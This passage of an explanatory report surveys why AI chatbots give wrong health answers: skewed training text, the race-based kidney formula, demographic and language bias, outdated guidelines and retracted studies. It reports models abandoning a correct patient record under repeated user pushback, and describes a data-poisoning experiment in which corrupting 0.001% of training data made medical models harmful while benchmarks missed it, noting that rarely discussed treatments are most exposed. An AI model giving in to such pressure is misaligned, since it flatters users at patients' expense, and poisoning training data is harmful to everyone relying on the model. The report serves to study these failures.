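Tripathi and colleagues used a different task, in which a user repeatedly contradicts a patient's record. A small medical model with 4 billion parameters abandoned the correct answer in 570 of 600 conversations. The team built detectors for false claims and for pressure from the user. When a detector fires, the software shifts some of the model's internal values towards a pattern associated with keeping to the record. With this change, the small model held out longer in 551 conversations and resisted pressure about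 as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but a model that holds out longer may still give in eventually.

The newer results also show that models accept false details, but the newer and older tests differ too much to establish whether the old percentages still apply.

### Whether planted falsehoods are a fair test

Allaf and Ozcan describe their questions as a stress test and warn against reading the results as everyday error rates. No patient will ask about a made-up term like serum neurostatin, and the mistakes people do make usually involve real drugs and diseases.

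In other ways the tests may be too easy. The discharge-note study asked models to look for errors, but few patients would ask for that when they paste in a note to find out what it means. Many tests also stop after one reply. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) argues that this misses the social pressure of a longer conversation, and in medical dialogues many models give in the first time a user pushes back. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* summarises work by Ping and colleagues, who found that fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so when they came after the model had answered.

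The best evidence on realistic mistakes comes from *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 33,090 questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, each with a reply from a verified clinician. They then used software to pick out 1,103 (about 3%) in which the clinician had corrected a false assumption instead of answering the question as asked. The true share is probably a little higher, because a physician found one missed case among 60 questions the software had passed over, and the team also dropped posts that depended on missing context.

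In an example based on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. It is red, she thinks there is a splinter in it, and she asks how to take it out. Infections in diabetic feet can become serious quickly, so she needs to see a doctor. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, and then explained how to do it safely. Sambara and colleagues found that models, even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, often mentioned the false assumption and then answered the question as if it were true.

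## How skewed training text distorts health answers

A person can describe their symptoms accurately and still get a wrong answer, because the text a model learned from covers medicine unevenly. It describes some people, conditions and treatments in far more detail than others, and in some languages more fully than in others. It also mixes reliable information with unreliable information.

### From the corpus to the answer

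The training penalty turns a skew in the text into a skew in the answers. Suppose a share q of the passages on a question give answer A and the rest give answer B. If the model gives A a probability p, its average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. As an illustration, if 90 passages describe a rash as red and 10 describe it as purple or dark brown, the model learns to predict "red" about 90% of the time. A low temperature setting makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.5, the 90% becomes 0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²), or 98.8%, so the chatbot would hardly ever mention the colour that people with dark skin should look for. If the person says they have dark skin, the model can draw on the passages about dark skin, but with so few of them it is more likely to guess.

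Some of the skew comes from the research itself, so collecting every genetics paper would not remove it. *A systematic review on the generative AI applications in human medical genetics* reports that over 80% of genome-wide association studies, which look for links between DNA variants and disease, used people of European ancestry. Risk scores based mainly on such studies are much less accurate for people of African or Hispanic ancestry.

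Writers also give some illnesses more attention than others, which is one reason models invent facts about rare diseases. Kim, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) that datasets dominated by wealthy health systems also leave models poorly prepared for regional differences in illness and terminology. Treatments probably get uneven coverage too. A new drug for back pain appears in trial reports, news stories and advertisements, while only a few leaflets advise people to keep walking. A model could therefore mention the drug first because more has been written about it, regardless of how well it works.

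### A kidney formula with a race multiplier

Doctors judge how well the kidneys filter blood by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), expressed in millilitres per minute and adjusted to a standard body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An estimate (eGFR) that stays below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

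A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a formula in 2009 that included the patient's race. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney research institute, gives it as

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if African American]

Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dL. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.329. The min and max terms take the smaller and the larger of the two numbers in brackets, so the formula treats creatinine differently above and below κ. The version without race, in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, is

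eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

with α now −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women.

For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, dividing 1.4 by 0.9 gives 1.556, so the min term equals 1 and drops out. The old formula gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.656 = 54.2, and the multiplier raises this to 62.8. The new formula gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.689 = 57.5. Only the new result is below the cut-off of 60. A chatbot that used the old formula could tell him he doesn't meet the threshold for kidney disease, and if he then asked about ibuprofen, it might leave out a warning he needs.

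The 2009 formula was the most widely used in the United States when its replacement appeared. Twelve years of papers, online calculators and lecture notes therefore contain the multiplier and may well outnumber the newer pages.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, found that chatbots repeated race-based medical claims. They put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes included race even when asked only how to calculate eGFR, and some replies defended this with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned race. All four described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that don't exist, but correctly denied any difference in brain size. Omiye and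 colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have corrected some of the more notorious falsehoods.

Those chatbots are now obsolete, and later tests gave mixed results. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the same nine questions to Google's medical models. Med-PaLM 2 answered the questions about lung capacity and brain size properly, but a closer reading of the answers found some of the same race-based content as in 2023. The five raters disagreed about what counted as bias, and no more than three of them flagged any one answer.

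Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the race multiplier in three models' GFR estimates. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white), and asked the models to estimate each patient's GFR. They fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers to find the race multiplier that best explained them. It was 1.153 for GPT-4, close to the old formula's 1.159, and 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well above it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it was only 1.008.

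These models date from 2023 and 2024. The prompts listed race beside the laboratory result, which may have made the models more likely to use race in their answers. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the same information and barely used race. It was presumably trained on much of the same medical literature, so a model can apparently learn from skewed text without repeating the skew.

### Identical patients with different labels

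Most skews are harder to find than a number in a formula. Researchers look for them by changing the description of a patient's background while keeping the clinical facts the same.

Omar and colleagues published the largest test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled low-income.

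*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models. We can't work out from the ratio alone how many patients this would affect, because rises from 1% to 6% and from 10% to 60% are both sixfold. Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions "occasionally".

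Few people tell a chatbot their income, but their wording can give similar clues. *MIRA* (2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese that asked for the same information in different ways. All five models left out more of the key medical content when the wording suggested that the person knew little about health. Some of these omissions may be reasonable simplifications, but they affect the people least able to fill in the gaps.

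Other follow-ups from 2026 look at particular settings. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied emergency triage. They examined sex and race together, because separate averages for women and for Black patients can hide an effect on Black women. Their language models handled missing data better than conventional machine learning did, but the researchers also found bias, as the title indicates. Tessler, Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 cases and compared a neutral version of each with 33 labelled versions. They also looked at the effect of clinical detail, which is useful because a model with few facts about the symptoms may rely more on the label.

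Skewed text can also influence what a model invents. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found that when GPT-3.5 wrote reports on 200 patients, 16 of the reports showed bias in how they restated the patient's information. For example, GPT-3.5 associated Black male patients with a safari trip in South Africa.

These experiments show that a label changes the answer, but they can't show which training text caused the change. The pattern also varies between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended less pain medication for women, while Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities in teaching cases. Differences in either the training text or later training could explain this.

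### Bias or a real difference in risk

Different answers for different groups aren't always wrong. Age and sex affect the risk of heart disease, for example, so a model that ignored them would give worse advice.

Checking a model's estimates against what happened to patients is one way to separate bias from real differences. Han and colleagues did this for heart disease by deriving a formula from GPT-4's risk estimates and applying it to 357,113 people in UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Given two people, the formula ranked the one who fell ill sooner as higher risk about 73.6% of the time, against 72.6% for a standard American calculator. However, a model that ranks patients well can still give them misleading numbers. The formula predicted an average ten-year risk of 13.7%, but only 6.4% of the people had a heart attack or stroke.

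Researchers can also compare a model's estimates of how common a disease is with the true figures. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites work in which GPT-4 overestimated how common prostate cancer, high blood pressure and HIV are among Black people, although ChatGPT's estimates for colon cancer were close to the real figures. Prostate cancer is more common in Black men, so GPT-4 exaggerated a real difference. Writers probably mention race more often when they consider it relevant to the disease, which would make the association stronger in the training text than it really is.

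The kidney formula is a harder case because the old multiplier matched a difference in the data. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* compares estimates with directly measured GFR. The table shows the median errors in mL/min/1.73 m².

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
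| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Removing race widened the gap between the groups' errors from 3.2 to about 7.6. But race is a poor stand-in for genetic differences, and adding a measurement of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, almost eliminates the median error for Black patients without using race. NIDDK supports measuring both substances where possible, especially when a result is near a cut-off.

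The man in the example is near a threshold. If his estimate of 57.5 is too low by the typical 3.6, his true rate is about 61. A good chatbot answer would give him the 57.5, explain that it is close to the threshold and suggest asking about a cystatin C test. Adding 16% because he is Black would still be wrong, even though the result might be closer to his true rate.

In the emergency cases, income doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan, so the difference in imaging is hard to justify. Homelessness can be relevant to care, since a doctor might reasonably admit someone who has nowhere to recover. Counting every difference as bias will therefore overstate the problem somewhat.

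### The same question in another language

Low-resource languages have little digital text for a model to learn from. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 28,800 samples spread evenly across 15 languages. It based most of the questions on MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations. On nonsensical health questions that a model should reject, DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.6% in English and 71.8% in Somali, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.8% and 78.7%.

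English scores were not always higher. In a test of whether models would express uncertainty, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% in English and 99% in Arabic. More training text may give a model more knowledge without making it more likely to abstain.

*HealMed* (2026) tested models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. On items with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

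The best models did much better than that average. For five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy was only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. GPT-5.4's written answers scored equally well in both groups. But across all ten models that wrote answers, 59.7% of the Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% in English. An AI model graded the written answers, and the team checked its grading against medical experts' only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement was poor in Japanese, so the Zulu scores are rather uncertain.

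Translation quality also complicates these comparisons. When experts corrected the machine translations, measured accuracy rose or fell by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. These changes are about as large as the language gap for the best commercial models.

Models can do slightly worse in French than in English, even though French has plenty of medical text. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues wrote 180 cases in French, translated them into English and had two physicians score five models' answers out of 18. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points. Most of the gap was in the reasoning, and only one model was significantly worse at the final diagnosis in French. The fifth model, OpenAI's o3, showed no overall difference, but its median score was a perfect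 18 in both languages, so the test may have been too easy to reveal one.

A model may score lower in a language because it knows less in that language or because it writes it badly. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested this with general questions. Answers that models wrote in English scored better after translation into Hindi than answers they wrote in Hindi. This suggests that the Hindi answers had weaker content, so a person who asks in Hindi may get worse information even when the grammar is perfect.

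### How little false text can alter a model

Comparing finished models can't prove that the training text caused an error. For that, researchers have to change the text and see what happens.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a widely used training dataset (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output, according to NYU Langone, where the team works. Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the affected models.

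False passages can make up a tiny share of a whole dataset but a large share of what it contains about one treatment. Suppose a corpus has a billion passages, of which 10,000 discuss a particular treatment. Adding another 10,000 false passages about that treatment would change only about 0.001% of the corpus, but half of the passages on the treatment would then be false additions. Rarely discussed treatments are therefore the most exposed. Benchmarks may miss the damage because their questions cover all of medicine, with few about any one treatment.

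The experiment simulated a deliberate attack on chosen topics. Ordinary mistakes on the web are more scattered and often appear alongside corrections, so the same amount of accidental misinformation would probably do less harm. The experiment still showed that false training text can cause harmful answers, which the tests with patient labels could only suggest.

The team also built a checker that compares a model's output with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter just as much to users.

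### Filtering, rebalancing and medical training

Developers can filter a corpus by deleting duplicates and dropping pages that look unreliable. Kim and colleagues recommend this for medical data, along with checks against current guidelines. But even a filter that removed 99% of false medical text could leave too much. If such text made up 0.1% of a corpus before filtering, about 0.001% would remain, the proportion that did harm in the poisoning experiment.

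Filtering can also create new skews. A filter that scores text by how closely it resembles polished English may discard patients' own accounts or text in other dialects, and these may be the best descriptions of how an illness affects some groups. Companies disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how much filtering has improved health answers. For the same reason, Omiye and colleagues could not determine why chatbots got some questions about race right and others wrong.

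Rebalancing means adding text about neglected groups or in neglected languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) introduced GlobMed, a medical dataset in 20 languages that together cover about 87% of the world's population. Seven of the languages are low-resource. But translation only partly solves the problem, because an American leaflet translated into Zulu still describes American patients and care.

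Multilingual training has had uneven results so far. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* found that the Aya models, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, still gave worse answers in Swahili. In *HealMed*, the open models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but Gemma's accuracy fell 9.7 points in the lower-resource languages and Qwen's fell 26.8. This suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, even between models of similar overall ability.

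Extra training on medical text can improve how well a model handles clinical language, but it has not removed these skews. Specialised models did badly on planted falsehoods, and Ghosh and colleagues found that they generally hallucinated more than large general models. *HealMed* reports that three medical models lost 13.6 to 20.8 points in the lower-resource languages. Most biomedical models are built mainly around English, so this training may widen the gap between languages. Small size does not fully explain these results, because one of the three models, HuatuoGPT-o1, has 72 billion parameters.

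## How outdated medical guidance persists in AI answers

Training text is skewed towards the past as well as certain people and languages. Superseded advice mostly stays online, as the kidney formula with a race multiplier has, so even without inventing anything, a chatbot can give advice that was good ten years ago but is wrong today.

### Why the old advice stays

When a new guideline is published, copies of the old one still contain the same recommendations in the same confident wording, usually with no note that a newer version exists. Leaflets, lecture notes and exam questions based on the old guideline also repeat its recommendations. The model learns from all of this text, whether or not it is current.

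Old advice has also had more time to accumulate in training data. Suppose a guideline from 2015 gains 100 mentions a year until a replacement appears in 2024, and the replacement then gains 100 a year. A corpus that ends in mid-2025 will contain about 900 mentions of the old advice and 150 of the new, so only 14% will be current. At that rate, the new advice would not catch up until 2033. This estimate is optimistic, because people keep mentioning a guideline after a medical society replaces it.

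Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found a similar advantage for older material in real training data. They counted how often the title of each systematic review from Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in such reviews, appears in the public training corpus of the model OLMo 2. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. However, a title count doesn't show how many passages repeat a review's conclusion.

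Asking what the 2024 guideline recommends can offset some of the imbalance, but most patients don't know which year's guideline they need, so they ask what to do.

### TempoMed-Bench

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose current advice over the advice it replaced. The researchers started with 23,195 apparent guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical research. A language model picked out the genuine guidelines and traced earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic, producing 3,411 guideline histories.

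TempoMed-Bench contains 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a recommendation that changed between two versions of a medical guideline. Where the full text of both versions was available, a model identified possible changes, and a stricter second check removed those that were only rewording.

One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, a blood sugar result in the diabetic range and a fatty liver. She wants to know whether she is obese. The question asks for the right approach under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. The options, in shortened form, are:

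| Option | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Use her waist measurement as well as BMI to confirm excess fat, and diagnose clinical obesity because of her diabetes and fatty liver | 2024 guideline (current) |
| Do not diagnose obesity, because her BMI is below 25, and treat her other conditions separately | 2022 guideline (superseded) |
| Diagnose obesity from her waist measurement alone | Distractor |
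| Order a body-fat scan, but make no diagnosis until her BMI reaches 25 | Distractor |
| I don't know | Abstention |

Guan and colleagues asked 14 models the questions without search, and repeated each question with the options rearranged. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer for five of the models. The remaining replies were invalid.

| Model | Current | Superseded | Either distractor | "I don't know" |
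|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 |

The distractors help separate outdated knowledge from guessing. GPT-5 chose the superseded answer about ten times as often as the average distractor, so its mistakes were far from random. Llama 3.1 8B chose it less than four times as often, which suggests more guessing. The comparison is imperfect because an answer a medical society once endorsed is bound to look more plausible than one nobody endorsed.

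GPT-4o has the lowest accuracy in the table, but only because it abstained so often. When it chose one of the two guideline answers, it chose the current one 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5. A patient may be better off with a model that abstains than with one that gives outdated advice.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, and Guan and colleagues found no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text, as in the example of the 2015 and 2024 guidelines. The decline may also be gradual because committees usually change a recommendation in response to trials published years earlier, so a model may have learned from the evidence before the guideline existed.

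A recent cutoff date is therefore only limited reassurance. A model with a 2025 cutoff may have learned a 2024 guideline much less well than one from 2014.

#### Questions about past advice

When asked the same questions about the older guideline's recommendations, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they had been for current advice. Doctors sometimes need the older recommendation, for instance to judge whether a decision in an old medical record was reasonable at the time.

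Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget historical knowledge during training. The wording of the answer options could also explain some of the gap. In the obesity question, the current answer is the most thorough. A model that tends to pick the most thorough option would do well on the current questions and badly on the historical ones, even if it had learned neither guideline.

The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. A correct set of answers switches from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the change. GPT-5 produced this pattern for 3.6% of the guideline changes, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and three smaller models for none. The test is harsh, because each pattern consists of 54 answers and a few errors can spoil it. But GPT-5's answers followed no recognisable pattern in 78% of cases,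 so they evidently bore little relation to when most of the changes took place.

#### Adding search

Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Accuracy without tools is higher here than in the main test, apparently because these figures exclude replies with no usable answer.

| Model and tools | Current advice | Historical advice |
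|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The tools changed accuracy by −3.15 to +14.14 percentage points. The largest gain was on historical questions, which few patients ask. For current advice, the best gain was 5.6 points, and two of the four combinations slightly reduced accuracy. In one failure, the tools found the right guideline but also returned other documents, and Guan and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to conflict among the retrieved documents.

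### Reviews with changed verdicts

*Facts Fade Fast* examines the problem using systematic reviews, which Cochrane updates as new studies appear. Vladika and colleagues collected 16,501 review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict changed for 512. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the verdict was that they may help, though perhaps only a little.

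Eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, answered the 512 questions from memory. The researchers marked each set of answers twice, first against the outdated verdicts and then against the latest ones. They used the F1 score, which for each verdict is

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

For a verdict such as "supported", P is precision, the share of the model's "supported" answers that match the answer key, and R is recall, the share of the key's "supported" verdicts that the model correctly identified. The final score averages F1 over the three verdicts. If a model scores higher against the outdated key than against the latest one, the researchers take this as a sign that it has memorised outdated knowledge.

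Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated key than against the latest one. Among those six, the gap was largest for Qwen 2.5, at 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest key, and OLMo 2 also scored higher against it, by a smaller margin. The models gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the questions.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that picked verdicts at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time. A tendency to favour one verdict can also affect the scores. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 questions but the latest verdict for only 160. A model that always gave that answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time and score about 5 points higher against the outdated answer key than against the latest one, even if it had memorised nothing. A model that always answered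 "supported" would score about 5 points higher against the latest key.

Real models do give some verdicts too often. *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024), an earlier study of 2,786 Cochrane questions, found that GPT-4 labelled 1,835 claims as supported when only 543 were. The F1 gaps in *Facts Fade Fast* could therefore reflect this tendency as much as outdated knowledge.

The evidence is clearer in the full set of 16,501 questions, where average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' cutoffs were in 2023, so they can't explain a decline that began years earlier. The decline fits both the falling title counts in OLMo's corpus and the gradual decline in TempoMed-Bench, although questions from newer reviews may also be harder.

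### Giving the model the new guideline

The obvious remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is to give it the current text. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested this for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. The World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on 29 March 2024, and the researchers questioned GPT-4 five days later, before it could have learned the new version.

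They wrote five cases for which the two guidelines gave different advice. One was a 36-year-old man with 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood and a raised liver enzyme. The 2015 guideline set the treatment threshold at 20,000 units and the 2024 guideline lowered it to 2,000, so he now qualifies. Another was a 14-year-old girl with significant liver scarring. The old recommendation covered only adults with cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, but the new one includes her.

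GPT-4 answered each case twice, once using only its training and once with the 2024 guideline attached as a file. Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with that guideline. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 judgements (51%) without the file to 32 (91%) with it. Without the file, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 advice.

The improvement is large, but five cases with one answer each way are a very small sample, and the doctors' agreement with one another was only fair. GPT-4 is also long out of date now. The two versions of the guideline overlap too. Both recommend the drug entecavir for a patient with weak bones and poor kidney function, so an answer based on the old guideline could be partly right by the new one.

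In October 2026, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested the same remedy on a far larger scale in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from the TempoMed guideline histories. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for up-to-date advice. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included all of the revised advice.

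| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included all of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Suppose an AI answer for the man with hepatitis B includes the fact that doctors now treat people at lower virus levels, but omits the requirement that the liver enzyme also be raised. This partly updated answer could still lead him to the right decision, but it could mislead a reader whose enzyme level is normal.

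Two doctors checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 were incomplete. Of those, 61 were also clinically wrong, so the missing details often mattered. But the last column partly measures thoroughness, because models were less likely to include everything when the new recommendation was long. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, and most of its failures were omissions and other distortions of the new advice.

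Outdated content appeared most often when a revision changed an existing recommendation. It was in 10.7% of answers about a change in a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness by 2.4 points, but made no clear difference to how many answers included the whole revision.

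These results support the main finding of the hepatitis B experiment, since even small models usually follow the new advice when given it. They also show that about one in twelve of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was clinically wrong under very favourable conditions, because a chatbot normally has to find the right guideline and work out whether it is the latest version.

### Retraining, and tests that go out of date

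Developers can also train a model on the new advice so that it doesn't depend on a search. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and recent American cancer guidelines. They turned recommendations that the model rejected into training questions, each contrasting the current advice with the model's own answer.

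The most useful training format grouped several similar patients with one shared list of possible answers, so the small model had to learn what distinguished the patients. Its accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, close to the 65.1% that GPT-5.4 scored without special training. Retrieval raised the small model's accuracy only to about 60%.

Another approach, knowledge editing, changes particular facts inside a model without broader retraining. Correcting one recommendation this way can evidently do considerable damage to the model's other abilities. One editing method reached 63.8% on the staging cases, but the model's score on a general test of conversations with clinicians fell from 0.247 to 0.099. Retraining with grouped questions instead raised that score slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263.

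Huang and colleagues also found that models lost marks on an older test, MedGUIDE, for being up to date, because the answers to its lung cancer questions came from guidelines that had since changed a great deal. After retraining, Qwen3-4B's score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its accuracy on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Its score on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, where the guideline hadn't changed, rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. A developer who looked only at the old lung cancer questions would have concluded that the update had failed.

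GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the same lung cancer questions. Because the answer key is largely outdated, this high score may mean that the model still reproduces a lot of superseded advice.

### Retracted studies

Journals retract articles that have serious problems, such as unreliable data. The journal usually marks its own copy, but other copies, news stories and later papers that cite the findings often carry no warning. A model's training data can therefore include the findings many times and the retraction only once or not at all.

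In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles from all fields of research. He chose articles that had attracted a lot of public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without web access, the models still labeled 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, often on the grounds that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

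The models did much better when a retraction was clearly marked. A separate set of ordinary articles happened to include three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. Given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Three articles is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the main problem is the missing label. The models also wrongly called about 0.1% of sound articles retracted, sometimes inventing a detailed retraction notice.

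Chatbots with search can check whether an article has been retracted, but they don't do so reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. They asked five questions for each article, starting with a request for an overview of the topic and ending with why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed specifically for research, didn't answer all five correctly for any article.

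The overview questions come closest to what a patient might ask. Retracted articles appeared without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics, depending on the tool; for ChatGPT 5, the figure was 3. Ten of the topics came from the most cited retracted articles on record, so the rate for ordinary topics is probably lower.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 about the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of all 93 answers. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but this doesn't show that it avoids them, because it made up references in 82 answers. The researchers worded each question to match a specific retracted paper, so these figures don't show how often such papers affect everyday answers.

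### When official advice is old or disputed

Even the latest guideline is sometimes out of date. In *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation*, Vélez, Velásquez-Salazar and colleagues (2026) examined 958 recommendations from Colombia's national clinical guidelines and from WHO guidance on health systems. They classed 425 (44.4%) as outdated and another 140 as nearly outdated.

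They made the count in April 2020 and defined "outdated" as five years since publication, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of the advice was wrong. Some recommendations stay sound for decades. But nobody had recently checked the outdated ones, and a chatbot that repeats one will be marked correct in any test that uses the official guideline as its answer key.

Current advice also differs between countries. The 2022 Korean guideline sets the threshold for obesity at a BMI of 25, whereas the usual international threshold is 30. A model trained mostly on English text could wrongly apply the international threshold to a patient in Seoul, even though that threshold is current.

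Models can make this kind of mistake with search switched on. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high in German to update a 2021 German guideline on a rare group of blood cancers. The models presented two drugs approved in the United States and one approved in Japan as the current standard of care, although the German guideline did not treat them that way.

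The models also anticipated only 37% to 40% of the 30 changes that German specialists published two months later. Anticipating such changes is harder than answering a patient's question, and some of the mismatches were matters of judgement. For example, the models replaced the older treatment with a new drug combination, while the specialists kept both as options.

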